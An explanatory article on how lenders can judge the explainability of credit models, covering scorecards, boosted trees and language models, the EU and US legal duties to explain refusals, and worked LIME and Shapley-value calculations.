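# Explainability as a Criterion for Choosing an AI Model: What Explanations Can and Cannot Establish

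## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainability is the extent to which a person can understand why an AI model produced a particular output. The research field that builds and tests explanations of model outputs is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods began as tools for computer scientists who wanted to see what their own models were doing, and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) points out that many of them still require a strong background in mathematics or computer science to understand. Organisations that use models to make decisions about people now also ask, before choosing a model, whether anyone will be able to explain its decisions. A yes means little until they have decided what counts as an explanation and who will read it.

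### A lender with three candidates

Take a lender that must accept or refuse applications for consumer loans and has three models to choose from.

Model A is a logistic-regression scorecard. It multiplies each fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, by a fixed weight and adds up the results to a total s. It then converts s into a probability of default, meaning failure to repay:

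p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are facts about the applicant, and the b's are the weights, which are the same for every applicant. The lender refuses applicants whose p is above a cut-off.

Model B consists of boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests (is the loan more than 30% of income?) that ends in a number. Training starts with one small tree and adds hundreds more, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. The model's score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) trained boosted models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. One of them has 500 trees, each up to eight tests deep, which allows for as many as 128,000 end points.

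Model C is a large language model that reads the application file itself, including bank statements and covering letters, and replies in text. Its reply depends on the prompt. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) listed 21 facts about a loan and asked for a probability of full repayment followed by a brief explanation. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) asked instead for "approve" or "deny" and, with a denial, one or more reason codes from a list of nine. Loan-origination firms have begun to build language-model agents into their work, according to *MortarBench* (2026), and *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan files against the bank's own lending rules.

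The scorecard is the easiest of the three to explain, but the lender has reason to look further because other models can be more accurate. On Pratama and Tseng's 6,517 test applications, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 borrowers who went on to repay and missed 473 who defaulted. A boosted-tree model wrongly flagged 22 and missed 410. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) used different data and also found boosted trees clearly better at separating good loans from bad ones.

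The case for the language model, model C, is different because it can use information that is never entered in a column, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. AlMarri and colleagues found that three open language models ranked borrowers less well than boosted trees did when both received the same columns of figures. But those were small models from 2024 with no training on loan records, so the result is a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

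### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose whole decision rule a person can inspect and follow. A small decision tree is interpretable, and so is a scorecard with a dozen lines, because a clerk with a calculator could reproduce any of its decisions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a scorecard with two hundred lines would barely be interpretable.

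Boosted trees and language models need a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a separate step produces after the model has decided. One common form is the feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to one output. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output, such as "with 15% less debt, you would have got the loan." A language model can also write a self-explanation, its own statement of why it gave an answer. In the template that AlMarri and colleagues used, the model gives the probability first, so that figure is already fixed when it writes the explanation.

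Official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns *why* a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns *how* its inner workings led there. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reverses these definitions, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe the academic convention, which is close to that of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. People can understand an interpretable model without further processing, while explainability involves secondary methods for models too complex for that. Researchers also use the terms loosely. AlMarri and colleagues, for example, call their boosted trees an "interpretable baseline", though they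 needed a post-hoc method to find out what the trees relied on.

The difference between these definitions can cost a buyer money. If a tender demands an "interpretable" model, a supplier using NIST's definition could comply by giving each applicant a sentence on why the model refused them, while one using the Financial Stability Institute's would have to show how the model works internally. From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model whose whole rule a person can follow, and "explanation" covers any account of what a model did, produced by any method.

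Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why a particular applicant was refused. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, and *Meaningful XAI* includes technical documentation, user manuals and interpretable models themselves in this category. A scorecard's table of weights serves both purposes, but a global explanation of a complex model may not show how an input affected a particular output. Pratama and Tseng found that income was the third most important input to their model overall, yet across the 100 applications they examined, it pushed the risk estimate up about as often as down. Some of that may be reasonable, since what an income implies depends on the size of the loan. But an applicant who is told that "income is one of our main factors" still doesn't know whether their own income counted for or against them.

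### Who wants an explanation

*Meaningful XAI* distinguishes four audiences, and in the lender's case each has a different job to do.

The developers want to find faults before the model goes live. They have time, can read a table of attributions, and will look at thousands of cases to spot problems such as a field that staff fill in only after a loan has gone bad.

The reviewer is the loan officer who sees the model's output and can override it. Reviewers have only minutes for each file, so a long explanation may serve them worse than a short one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says such users need "appropriate trust", which includes distrusting the model when it is wrong.

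Applicants who are refused may want recourse or contestation. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong and asking for its reversal. Advice to cut one's debt by 15% helps with recourse, but it does not help an applicant whose debts the lender recorded wrongly. That applicant needs to see the figures that went into the model.

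Auditors and supervisors care about patterns across many decisions and about records they can check. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that their demand for formality and accountability may conflict with end-users' desire for simplicity and managers' need to build trust.

The work of Agarwal and colleagues shows that an auditor's evidence can be very different from anything an applicant would see. They ran 8,373 real mortgage applications twice each, changing only the neighbourhood's minority share of population and its income relative to the wider area, which they matched closely between the two versions. For applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the same applications when they carried the details of a mostly white neighbourhood. None of the nine reason codes names the neighbourhood,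 so an applicant could not have found this pattern by reading their own refusal.

### One refusal, four questions

People who call a decision "explainable" may have any of four questions in mind. Does the explanation convince its reader? Does it match what the model did? Would another method or another model produce the same reasons? Was the decision right? A worked case from Pratama and Tseng shows that the answers can differ. Their full system combines four sets of boosted trees with a neural network, which makes it similar to model B.

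The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and has no previous default on file. The applicant wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimates a 94% probability of default, and a lender relying on it would refuse the loan. Pratama and Tseng then passed the main feature attributions to a small language model, which wrote a paragraph for the loan officer. The paragraph attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and housing status, and added that the loan's purpose raised the risk further.

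The paragraph reads well and states the level of risk correctly. Pratama and Tseng judge that it would pass casual review, though they did not test it on loan officers. This quality is called plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually drove the model's output. The paragraph contradicts the attributions, according to which the applicant's age, income and venture purpose all lowered the estimated risk. The size of the loan raised it most, by a wide margin, and the paragraph never mentions it. This does not prove the paragraph unfaithful, because the attributions are themselves estimates of what the model did and would have to be tested separately. It is also a single case with a weak writer, and Pratama and Tseng draw no failure rate from it. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability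 Tools in Credit Risk*, language models that had only to restate a ranking of factors from a logistic regression produced 1,500 outputs without one invented or duplicated factor. So the fault is avoidable, but a reader of the finished paragraph cannot tell whether the writer avoided it.

Pratama and Tseng computed attributions with two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, which agreed only partly. Across the applications they examined, the two rankings shared eight of their top ten factors but only one of their top three. LIME's top factor, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

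Changing the model also changed the reasons. A logistic regression on the same data gave some of its largest weights to the interest rate and previous defaults, but these ranked twelfth and sixteenth out of seventeen in the combined system. Pratama and Tseng attribute the difference to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects both. If another applicant had a default on file, the logistic regression's reasons would include it, but the combined system's would probably omit it, even though the default had affected the decision through the grade. Such an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead the applicant about what counted against them.

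The attributions do not show whether the refusal was right. A loan as large as a year's income does look risky, so it is reassuring that loan size tops the list. But suppose a clerk had typed the applicant's income into the loan-amount box by mistake, and the real request was for $9,200. The attributions would be the same and would describe the model just as accurately, but the refusal would be a blunder. Checking the original form would reveal the error. Attributions also do not show whether 94% is a sound estimate. To find out, Pratama and Tseng had to compare predicted risks with actual defaults. The system's average error was 0.117, above the 0.05 their protocol allowed.

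### Why the choice of model comes into it

The lender cannot fully separate choosing the most accurate model now from deciding how to explain its decisions later, because the type of model and the access its supplier grants determine which explanations anyone can produce.

| What the lender has | For one decision | For the model as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | The points behind the applicant's total | The table of weights |
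| Boosted trees, built in-house | Attributions and counterfactuals | Attributions averaged over many applicants |
| Boosted trees, bought as a scoring service | Whatever reasons the supplier returns, plus tests with altered applications if the contract allows them | The supplier's documents and the lender's own tests |
| Language model with downloadable weights | Self-explanations, tests with altered files, measurements of internal activity | Tests over many files, studies of internal activity |
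| Language model behind a supplier's interface | Self-explanations and tests with altered files | The supplier's documents and tests over many files |

An entry in the table can still require a lot of computation. To estimate attributions for a single loan with 21 inputs, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 calls to the language model, even with the more efficient method. They estimated that the alternative would take roughly 2,200. Boosted trees can make that many predictions almost instantly, but a language model that has to read a long file each time is much slower. Unlike columns of figures, a file of letters and statements also has no ready-made list of inputs, so someone has to decide whether the units are words, paragraphs or whole documents before computing any attribution.

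Lenders often have poor access to the workings of the AI they use. Agarwal and colleagues quote an industry figure that 63% of mortgage lenders using AI rely on third-party products. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside the firm. Few lenders can afford to build their own large language model, and suppliers may be unwilling to disclose how their models work or what they were trained on. Supervisory guidance can also differ by model. In the United States, the OCC (2026), which oversees national banks, wrote its new examiner framework mainly for generative and agentic systems such as model C, while its existing model-risk principles cover the scorecard and the boosted trees.

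If an applicant contests a refusal six months later, a lender that used the scorecard can reproduce the decision from the old table of weights and the figures on file. If the lender used a hosted language model, the supplier may have replaced the version that made the decision. Even the same version can give a different answer to the same file, because such models normally pick each word partly at random. Unless the lender has secured continued access to the old version and kept the exact prompt, settings and reply, nobody will be able to run the case again, and the only explanation left will be the one the model generated at the time.

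## What laws and supervisors require an explanation to show

Whether such a leftover explanation would satisfy the law depends on where the lender operates and who is asking. Most of the relevant texts require an explanation to be clear but do not specify how closely it must match the model. The clearest exceptions are European data-protection law, as the EU's highest court interpreted it in 2025, and the American rules on credit refusals. Both require a lender to give the actual reasons for its decision, but neither specifies how it should prove that it has found them.

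### The Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection regulation, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The controller, the organisation that determines why and how it uses the personal data, must provide this information.

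The leading judgment on this duty is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached its result, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score, but that score showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information did not match the profiling behind the refusal. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

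The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, and a clear account of some other calculation would not meet this requirement. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the unfavourable result. The Court added that a controller must explain even a complex system. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the decision used.

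For the lender's scorecard, a short list of the applicant's points and the pass mark would probably be enough. A self-explanation from model C, the language model, would be a weaker answer. It might be intelligible, but the lender would still need evidence that it described what the model had done.

Under the judgment, a national court could find it sufficient for an explanation of a credit profile to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, read this as a preference for counterfactual explanations. Their practical advantage is that a lender can test them by running the altered application through the model. However, many different changes can turn a refusal into an approval, and the Court did not say which ones the controller must report. Bauer and colleagues warn that a bank could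 choose changes that put the responsibility on the applicant, such as a higher income, and leave out any that would expose an unlawful pattern.

CK herself may never be able to check what the agency tells her. The Vienna court's expert wanted her to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have tested whether the stated rule produced the scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not order this disclosure. Where a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible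 with EU law.

This leaves checking to bodies that, in the view of Bauer and colleagues, often lack the technical knowledge for it. Procedure also varies by country. In Austria, a data-protection authority can examine the secret material in private. In Germany, people can enforce this right only in the civil courts, where confidentiality orders bind third parties but do not keep the material from the opposing side. Bauer and colleagues link this risk of disclosure to the choices of Schufa, the German credit agency, which uses only logistic regression and boosted trees. It gives consumers simplified explanations through an app and discloses full details only to data-protection authorities.

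In 2025 a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, required a more exact explanation, ordering a credit agency to disclose how it had weighted each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. If an applicant scores 640 but would have scored 655 without a recent change of address, the change lowered the score by 15 points. This is simple to calculate for a scorecard, but in a system like Pratama and Tseng's, where the loan grade already reflects past defaults, removing the default record may barely change the score, and the applicant would get an accurate but misleading answer.

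Explaining a decision with SHAP can also raise a legal problem, because this attribution method compares an applicant with reference records that often come from the model's training data. The GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes, so a lender might have to show that using past applications to explain a new decision is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Bauer and colleagues point out that neither the Bayreuth court nor the Court of Justice addressed this conflict. Both courts treated producing explanations as part of the duty of transparency.

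### The Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, so it may not apply when a loan officer signs off on the model's recommendation. The recast Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers that case because its Article 18(8) applies wherever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

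The directive gives the consumer a right to human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness", as Bauer and colleagues quote it. The creditor's explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A recital also mentions the main variables. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender therefore needs staff who can explain the model's part in a decision, and an automatic paragraph at the bottom of a refusal letter is unlikely to be enough.

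The directive has no equivalent of the Court's phrase "actually applied". It implicitly requires some faithfulness, since an explanation of an assessment that never took place would hardly count as an explanation of "the assessment". But it does not address the harder case, in which a lender honestly reports attributions that turn out to be poor estimates of what the model did.

### The AI Act and its new dates

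The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes a system's deployer, which uses it, from its provider, which develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A lender that builds its own boosted trees is both, while one that buys a scoring service is normally only the deployer.

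Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. It must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. This is a global explanation for specialists, and it need not explain any individual refusal. Smaller firms can provide the documentation in a simplified form.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make its system transparent enough for the deployer "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also cover any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such features could say so and still comply with that item, although it would have to meet the general transparency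 requirement in some other way.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. The word "correctly" suggests that an interpretation must match the model, and a misleading attribution could lead overseers to misinterpret the output. But the article mentions the available interpretation tools only as something to take into account, and sets no standard for how accurate they must be.

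*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, the right to request from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it covers a different subject from the GDPR right. A lender could truthfully say that a model's risk estimate led to an automatic refusal without saying which facts produced the estimate. Whether the "main elements of the decision" include those facts is open to interpretation, and Bauer and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how its wording relates to that of the GDPR.

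*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The postponement includes Articles 11, 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which on paper has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right before December 2027.

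The timing of the lender's choice may also matter. Under the amended transitional rule, when a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. A private lender that starts using a scorecard in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside these duties for years. A lender using a hosted language model would be less certain of this, because the supplier may replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply in either case.

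### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law requires less explanation than European law but is more specific about what the applicant must receive. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

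The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for refusal, even if the applicant would find its connection with creditworthiness puzzling. A language model that picks its reasons from a fixed list may be unable to meet this requirement. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, the neighbourhood affected decisions but the list had no code for it. A lender in that position could not comply by choosing the nearest code, and would also have to deal with the possibility that the decision was discriminatory.

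The commentary is less strict about how creditors present their reasons. It states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require a creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A creditor can simply list "length of residence." This reason may be accurate, but it does not tell the applicant whether two more years at the same address would have made a difference.

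It also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons from a scorecard. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant receives these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
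| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 24 | 12 | 25 | 13 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in credit history when compared with those who narrowly passed, but in missed payments when compared with everyone. Both methods use the scorecard's true points, and both are lawful. So a rule that requires the actual reasons does not guarantee a single ranking of them, even when anyone can read the model.

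The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that creditors could not use a model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, warned creditors against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when it did not reflect the real reason.

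The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, including its clearest statement that lenders had to check their post-hoc explanations. The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the commentary on accurate reasons. A lender that relies on unchecked attributions still risks giving inaccurate reasons.

Some states are adding their own rules. In September 2025, California approved regulations that, according to Bauer and colleagues, will require businesses using automated decision-making technology to assess its risks, notify consumers beforehand, and offer an opt-out and an appeal.

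### What bank supervisors ask for

A bank also has to satisfy its supervisor that it understands its models. Supervisors call this area model risk management, and it covers how a bank develops, documents, tests and monitors its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States as they stood in September 2025. Only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability. In the others it was implicit, for example where directors were expected to understand models well enough to challenge them, or where independent validators had to judge whether a model was conceptually sound.

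The American guidance in the review dated from 2011, and a 2021 OCC handbook added AI. Under the 2011 guidance, business units were expected to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. Under the handbook, examiners considered whether the level of explainability was appropriate to the model's use. This approach gives examiners discretion and does not prescribe any particular explanation.

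Canada's supervisor, OSFI, was more direct in the 2023 draft of its guideline E-23. OSFI expected validators to ensure that the people concerned could understand a model, and it expected the way a model reached an outcome to be explainable. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

None of these guidelines can remove the technical limits of the explanations themselves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five:

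- An explanation may not faithfully represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population or another set of data.
- There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The lack of an accepted measure of accuracy for explanations is especially awkward for supervisors because it makes the other faults harder to prove. An examiner can obtain attributions from a bank, but there is no agreed standard for how accurate they must be. Partial tests exist, though the bank and the examiner have to agree on which ones to accept.

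Under the guidelines, supervisors also expect banks to rate each model by its risk and to apply stricter controls to riskier ones. Complexity raises the rating, so an opaque model in an important use will usually be rated high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, "somewhat ironically", explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. This is reasonable, because a bank should take more care over what it understands least. But the lender would have the weakest tools for explaining its language model, the model that would be examined most closely.

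Explanation requirements are harder to meet when a firm buys its model from a supplier, and supervisors disagree about what the firm should do then. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs and observing the outputs) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's guidance accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Few banks could use a hosted language model for lending under a literal reading of that rule.

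### Whether to accept less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. Supervisors would first require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, with evidence of how much better it performs in a range of scenarios. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explainability.

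The permission would apply only if the shortfall in explainability were limited, and the supervisor would take account of the risks of the particular use. Banks might also have to test repeatedly whether outputs stayed consistent, let third parties do the same, and strengthen human oversight and data controls. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme conditions, and for important uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly. For models that help to set a bank's minimum capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tighter limits, such as allowing them only for certain types of exposure.

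Their case against prohibiting complex models is that a bank confined to simple ones may misjudge risks that a better model would catch, which harms borrowers as well as the bank. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about recent migrants and young adults, whose short credit records contain little that a simple model can use. A complex model may correctly classify some of them as good risks, although its decisions will be harder to explain to them.

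Other supervisors lean towards simpler models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems and use complex ones to challenge and refine their traditional models. Insurers could also consider simpler alternatives where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. If a model can be read directly, nobody has to estimate how faithful an explanation of it is, so the lack of a measure of faithfulness is not a problem. A paper by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute adds that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, so choosing an interpretable model does not always mean giving up accuracy.

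The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much accuracy a lender would give up by choosing an interpretable model. The loss looked large when Pratama and Tseng compared logistic regression with boosted trees, but plain logistic regression is not the strongest interpretable model. Generalised additive models, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also class as interpretable, can give each input a curved effect instead of a single fixed weight. A lender should include one in the comparison before concluding that it needs an opaque model.

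Even where the accuracy gap is real, the proposed exemption has a weakness, because a bank can measure better performance on past loans but has no comparable way to show that a gap in explainability is "limited". Repeating the tests would reveal unstable outputs, but even a perfectly consistent model can produce its outputs for reasons nobody has identified. The proposal is more convincing for internal uses, such as spotting loans that need a second look, than for refusing applicants. A supervisor can relax its own guidance on model risk but cannot waive an applicant's rights under the GDPR or ECOA.

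### The duties and the four questions

These texts call for an explanation that the reader can understand or use, and none requires it to persuade the reader. The table records this standard under the question of whether an explanation convinces. In several of the texts, the explanation is also meant to help people challenge a decision, which is different from requiring it to prove the decision right.

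| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Does it convince? | Does it match the model? | Would another method give the same reasons? | Was the decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person concerned | Must be concise and intelligible | Required: the procedure "actually applied" | Not required | Not required |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor to consumer | Must be clear and comprehensible | Implied | Not required | Not required; the consumer can request a review |
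| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider to authorities | Must be clear and comprehensive | Required of the system description, not of individual explanations | Not required | Not required for individual decisions |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and human overseers | Must allow them to interpret outputs | Implied by "correctly interpret" | Not required | Not required; overseers must be able to override |
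| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Must be clear and meaningful | Implied | Not required | Not required |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Must be specific | Required: factors "actually considered or scored" | Not required; several methods are lawful | Not required |
| Model-risk guidance | Bank to supervisor | Must allow informed challenge | Implied by validation | Not generally required | Tested across many decisions, not for each one |

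## Feature attributions and counterfactuals: how they are computed and what they state

A lender that uses boosted trees or a language model has to compute its reasons for refusing an application, usually with LIME, Shapley values or counterfactual search. All three methods run the model on altered versions of the application and record how the output changes. Each method alters the application and summarises the results differently, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

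A small invented example shows the arithmetic. An applicant owes €18,000 and has missed two payments. The lender compares this person with a reference applicant who owes €6,000, has missed none, and is otherwise identical. The model estimates these risks of default:

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000 of debt | 10% | 30% |
| €18,000 of debt | 20% | 60% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 35%, so it refuses this applicant, whose risk is 60%. The extra €12,000 of debt adds 10 points to the risk of someone with a clean record but 30 points to the risk of someone who has missed two payments. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it causes much of the trouble with feature attributions because they have to express it as one number per input.

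### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single applicant. It makes altered copies of the application and has the model score each one. It gives every copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then it fits a linear model to the scores by choosing the intercept a and coefficients b that minimise

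Σₖ wₖ × (f(zₖ) − a − b₁zₖ₁ − … − bₙzₖₙ)²

Here zₖ is the k-th copy, wₖ is its weight, and f(zₖ) is the model's output for it. The coefficients are the explanation, and most versions add a penalty that keeps them small.

Suppose the copies are the four applications in the table. The original has a weight of 1, the two copies with one change have ½ each, and the copy with both changes has ¼. Without a penalty, the best fit gives 23 points to debt and 33 to missed payments. Equal weights would give 20 and 30. If the weights fall off very steeply, the results approach 30 and 40, the drops in risk from changing each input alone. The credit model doesn't determine which weights are right, so whoever sets up LIME has to choose them.

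In practice, LIME uses many more copies and usually generates them at random. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generated 100 copies for each explanation by adding random noise to the example's figures. A second run generates different copies, so it may give somewhat different coefficients.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. For a credit model, the inputs are the participants and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference risk. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and all other inputs have the reference values. With n inputs, the share of input i is

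φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding i to S.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If debt is added first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. If it is added after missed payments, it raises the risk from 30% to 60%, or 30 points. Debt's share is the average of the two, 20 points. Missed payments add 20 points when they come first and 40 when they come second, so their share is 30. The shares add up to 50 points, which is the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference's.

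This exact sum is called efficiency. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists it with three other properties, and the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies all four. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), an input that never changes the output gets zero (uninformativeness), and an input's share in a sum of models is the sum of its shares in each model (additivity).

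In a scorecard's total, the points for one factor don't depend on the other factors, so each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points on it minus the reference points. The two comparisons that the commentary on Regulation B accepts therefore amount to Shapley values with different references.

The uniqueness result leaves open what it means for an input to be "absent", and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different definitions produce different Shapley values. In the interventional version, the tool fills absent inputs with values from the reference applicants, whatever the other inputs are. In the observational version, it averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. If people with two missed payments usually also carry heavy debts, learning about the missed payments raises the expected debt. In this version, an input that the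 model never uses can receive a share because it predicts one that the model does use.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Each input can be present or absent, so n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, known as coalitions. The 21 loan facts that AlMarri and colleagues gave their language models have 2,097,152 coalitions. SHAP, the family of tools that computes Shapley values for machine-learning models, therefore usually estimates them from a sample. For tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues averaged results across 500 sampled coalitions and 100 reference records, which took about 50,000 model evaluations per explanation.

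Boosted trees avoid most of this computation. A path through a tree eight tests deep involves at most eight inputs, so at most 256 coalitions matter for each end point. Because the attributions are additive, the tool can then sum the results from all the trees. The answer is exact, but only for the chosen treatment of absent inputs. It normally applies to the model's raw score, before it is converted to a probability.

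### Why subtracting a share gives the wrong answer

Paying off €12,000 would bring the applicant's debt down to the reference level of €6,000. With that debt and two missed payments, the risk in the table is 30%, which is below the 35% limit, so the lender would approve the loan. But an applicant who learns that debt accounts for 20 of the 60 points may reasonably conclude that the repayment would only lower the risk to 40%, which is still above the limit, and that it would therefore be pointless.

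The Shapley calculation is correct. The 20 points are an average over two situations, one with the missed payments and one without, and only the first is the applicant's. If there were no interaction, the number would be the same in both situations and the subtraction would give the right result.

The shares also depend on the reference applicant. The next table varies that applicant and keeps the model and the refused applicant the same. Its last row uses two more model outputs: a 28% risk for someone with €30,000 of debt and a clean record, and a 70% risk for someone with the same debt and two missed payments.

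| Reference applicant | Reference risk | Share of debt | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000, none missed | 10% | +20 | +30 |
| €18,000, none missed | 20% | 0 | +40 |
| €6,000, two missed | 30% | +30 | 0 |
| €30,000, none missed | 28% | −9 | +41 |

In the second row, debt has a share of zero only because the applicant and the reference applicant owe the same amount. In the last row, debt counts in the applicant's favour because the reference applicant owes more. More debt still raises the risk in every version of the example.

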